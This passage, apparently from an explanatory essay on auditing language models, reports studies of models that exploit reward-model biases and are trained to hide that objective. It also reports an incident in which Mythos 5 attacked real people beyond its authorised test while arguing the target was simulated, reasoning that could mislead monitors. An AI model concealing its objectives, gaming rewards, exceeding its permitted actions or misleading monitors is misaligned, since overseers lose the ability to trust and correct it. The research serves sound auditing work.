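For comparison, they ran the same reinforcement learning on the original Llama and on a version that they had first trained to ignore cues. These are the averages for the five kinds of cue that the first stage left out:

| First stage | Admission rate, before reward | Admission rate, after reward | Undisclosed, before reward | Undisclosed, after reward |
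|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| Training to admit cues | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

By the end, all three models followed the cues at least 99% of the time. Training a model to ignore cues turned out to be the worst precaution, though it had looked like the best beforehand, because the model learned from the reward to follow cues again and by then had nearly stopped mentioning them.

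The rise from 43% to 94% is striking because nobody rewarded the admissions. It fits Biddulph's account of the loan model, in which reward strengthens any text that accompanies a successful answer. Reasoning that names the cue probably leads to the cued answer more reliably than reasoning that doesn't, so it is rewarded more often and becomes more common. The original Llama almost never wrote such reasoning, so there was little for the reward to strengthen. The initial training slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary questions (70%, compared with 73% for the original), but after reinforcement learning the two models were about level, at 63% and 65%.

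It is less clear that the model learned to recognise what influenced it. Claude wrote the admissions in the training texts, so the model may have simply learned to name any odd cue in the prompt and then follow it. After reinforcement learning, the model follows nearly every cue, so this rule almost always produces a true admission. The admission rate alone therefore cannot distinguish the rule from self-knowledge. An auditor also needs to know how often the model reports being influenced by a cue that had no effect, which Turpin and colleagues treat as a separate measure.

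For a bank, the simpler rule might be enough if it covers the right feature. Nationality is one of several ordinary entries on an application form, so it stands out less than a professor's opinion does in an exam question. The bank could make other copies of the model depend on age or occupation, train them to report it, then test whether a copy that learns to favour Norwegians for reward also reports doing so.

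### A model with a secret

An auditor usually does not know what to look for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes a blind exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025 to test how well people manage under that condition. One group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective, and four teams who knew nothing about it had about three days to find out what was wrong.

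The objective concerned reward models, the networks that score a chat model's outputs during training in place of human judges. The group wrote documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. After Claude had learned the documents' claims, the group trained it to exploit 47 of the biases. Claude then also exploited the other five, as well as new ones described in fictional news articles within a conversation. This is good evidence of a general strategy of doing whatever reward models score highly, because 47 separate habits would not extend to a bias Claude had only just read about.

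At this point the model sometimes admitted its objective when asked to explain its behaviour. This would have made the exercise too easy, so the group trained it to keep quiet. They added a severe penalty for any such admission to the fictional biases, and included interrogation attempts in its reinforcement learning. When the model did not tell the teams its objective, it was therefore withholding the information, as it had been trained to do.

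| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | An internal feature linked to the fictional documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Internal features and prefilled replies | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, without feature tools | Prefilled replies and keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find the objective | 70 or more |

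The feature tools were sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into simpler units, called features, and show examples of the training texts that activate each one. A researcher on the first team gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours, looked at the active features, and found one whose example texts were the fictional documents.

Direct questions revealed little. When the fourth team asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, it gave itself 8.5 on average. The rating was fair, but it didn't show whom the model was trying to please. The team identified fewer than 15% of the model's odd behaviours and could not rule out that someone had trained each one separately.

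Indirect questions worked much better. The third team prefilled the model's reply with the start of a private note about what it should remember not to mention, and collected hundreds of continuations, in which reward models and an Oxford study kept appearing. The team had found the documents slightly earlier through a lucky search for an invented person's name, but Marks and colleagues think that searching for the recurring terms would have found them immediately. The model's training had taught it to conceal its objective but not the facts on which the objective depended, and when somebody asked it directly about the Oxford study, it listed all 52 biases.

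This is encouraging for audits of models with secrets, but it is weaker evidence about strategies that a model has never seen described in words. Claude had read documents about every bias, and the successful teams all had those documents in their data. Marks and colleagues warn that language models may struggle to verbalise information that their training data does not state explicitly. No document in the loan model's training data states that it favours Norwegians, so a keyword search and a prefilled note may both turn up nothing.

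The adapter tests used a copy of this model, rebuilt on Llama and trained to give answers its scorer would rate highly. Over 100 questions, the copy named 16 of its behaviours but never the objective, even though it was also trained on documents describing the biases. An adapter's failure to elicit a strategy is therefore weak evidence that the model has no usable information about it.

### When answers and actions disagree

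A model that gives good answers may not act on them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people who had no part in the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, the model described its target as simulated.

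Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulation where nobody could be harmed. They gave the model varying amounts of information that the target was a real outsider, then either let it continue with its task or asked it about the situation. With more information, it more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Its conduct did not change, and with the most information it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

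Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between behaviour and answers depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

Ignorance is a poor explanation for this, since the models could state the relevant fact. But the questions were about harm and the limits of the task, and a model can answer those correctly without predicting its own behaviour. Similarly, an auditor who asks the loan model whether lenders should favour Norwegians will learn how it answers questions about fairness, but little about which applicants it approves.

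The reasoning that the models wrote while acting was no more reliable a guide. Each model considered harm to real people in between 11% and 57% of its runs that ended in an attack. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the target was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model they compared, and every invalid argument they identified, across all models, favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, because confusion alone should produce errors in both directions. Arcuschin and colleagues made a similar argument from one-sided errors in answers about rivers and film dates.

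Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a related incident, in which the company's automated monitor would probably not have raised an alarm because the model's bad argument appeared to justify its actions. They acknowledge that their own study has the same weakness, since it relies on what the models wrote and has no clear way to verify it. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it said it was an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may have already suspected a test without writing it down.

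These doubts also apply to the documents in which companies argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the report's argument in a review written for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, a reason that doesn't depend on what the models say about themselves. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

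### Confessions, denials and explanations

A favourable verdict from Claude on its own safety would be weak evidence if a dangerous model would have written the same. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer | behaviour) / P(answer | no behaviour)

The odds are the chance that the model has the behaviour divided by the chance that it does not. The fraction at the end compares how often models with and without the behaviour give that answer. If both groups give it equally often, the fraction is 1 and the auditor learns nothing from the answer.

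Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan models, 200 of which favour some nationality. It applies an introspection adapter that performs as the one above did on deliberate underperformance, so that 33.0% of the models with a preference confess to one, and so do 15.8% of the others. For simplicity, every model that does not confess counts as denying it:

| Answer | Models with a preference | Models without | Chance of a preference, given this answer |
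|---|---|---|---|
| Confession | 66 | 126 | 34% |
| Denial | 134 | 674 | 17% |

Before asking, the auditor would put the chance that any one model has a preference at 20%. A denial lowers it only to 17%, because two thirds of the models with a preference also deny having one. A confession raises it to 34%, so a model that confesses still probably doesn't have a preference.

Asking a model the same question again may add little evidence, because one trained habit can produce every denial. Ten independent denials would lower the chance that the model has the strategy to about 2.5%, but if one habit produced all ten, the last nine add no evidence.

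Unlike a denial, a confession gives the auditor a specific claim to test, which is a practical advantage the table leaves out. If a model says it favours Norwegians, the auditor can check this on matched applications. The model is also unlikely to have named the right nationality by chance, unless the question suggested it. The third team in Anthropic's exercise used the model's words in this way, as leads to check against the data.

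The same applies to explanations. Arditi and colleagues' loan model did not cite nationality either before or after training made it decisive. An explanation in terms of income was about equally likely in both cases, so it gave almost no evidence about the hidden rule. Suppose training like Turpin and colleagues' led a loan model to report the influence of nationality in 94% of the decisions it affected, and never otherwise. Silence about nationality would then reduce a 20% chance that it had affected a given decision to about 1.5%.

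But auditors can measure these rates only on behaviours they already know about, usually because somebody planted them. The rates may be worse for other behaviours. In one test, the *Introspection Adapters* researchers planted two behaviours in the original model before copying it and training the adapter, so the behaviours were normal for every copy. The adapter still elicited them, but in only 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours later.
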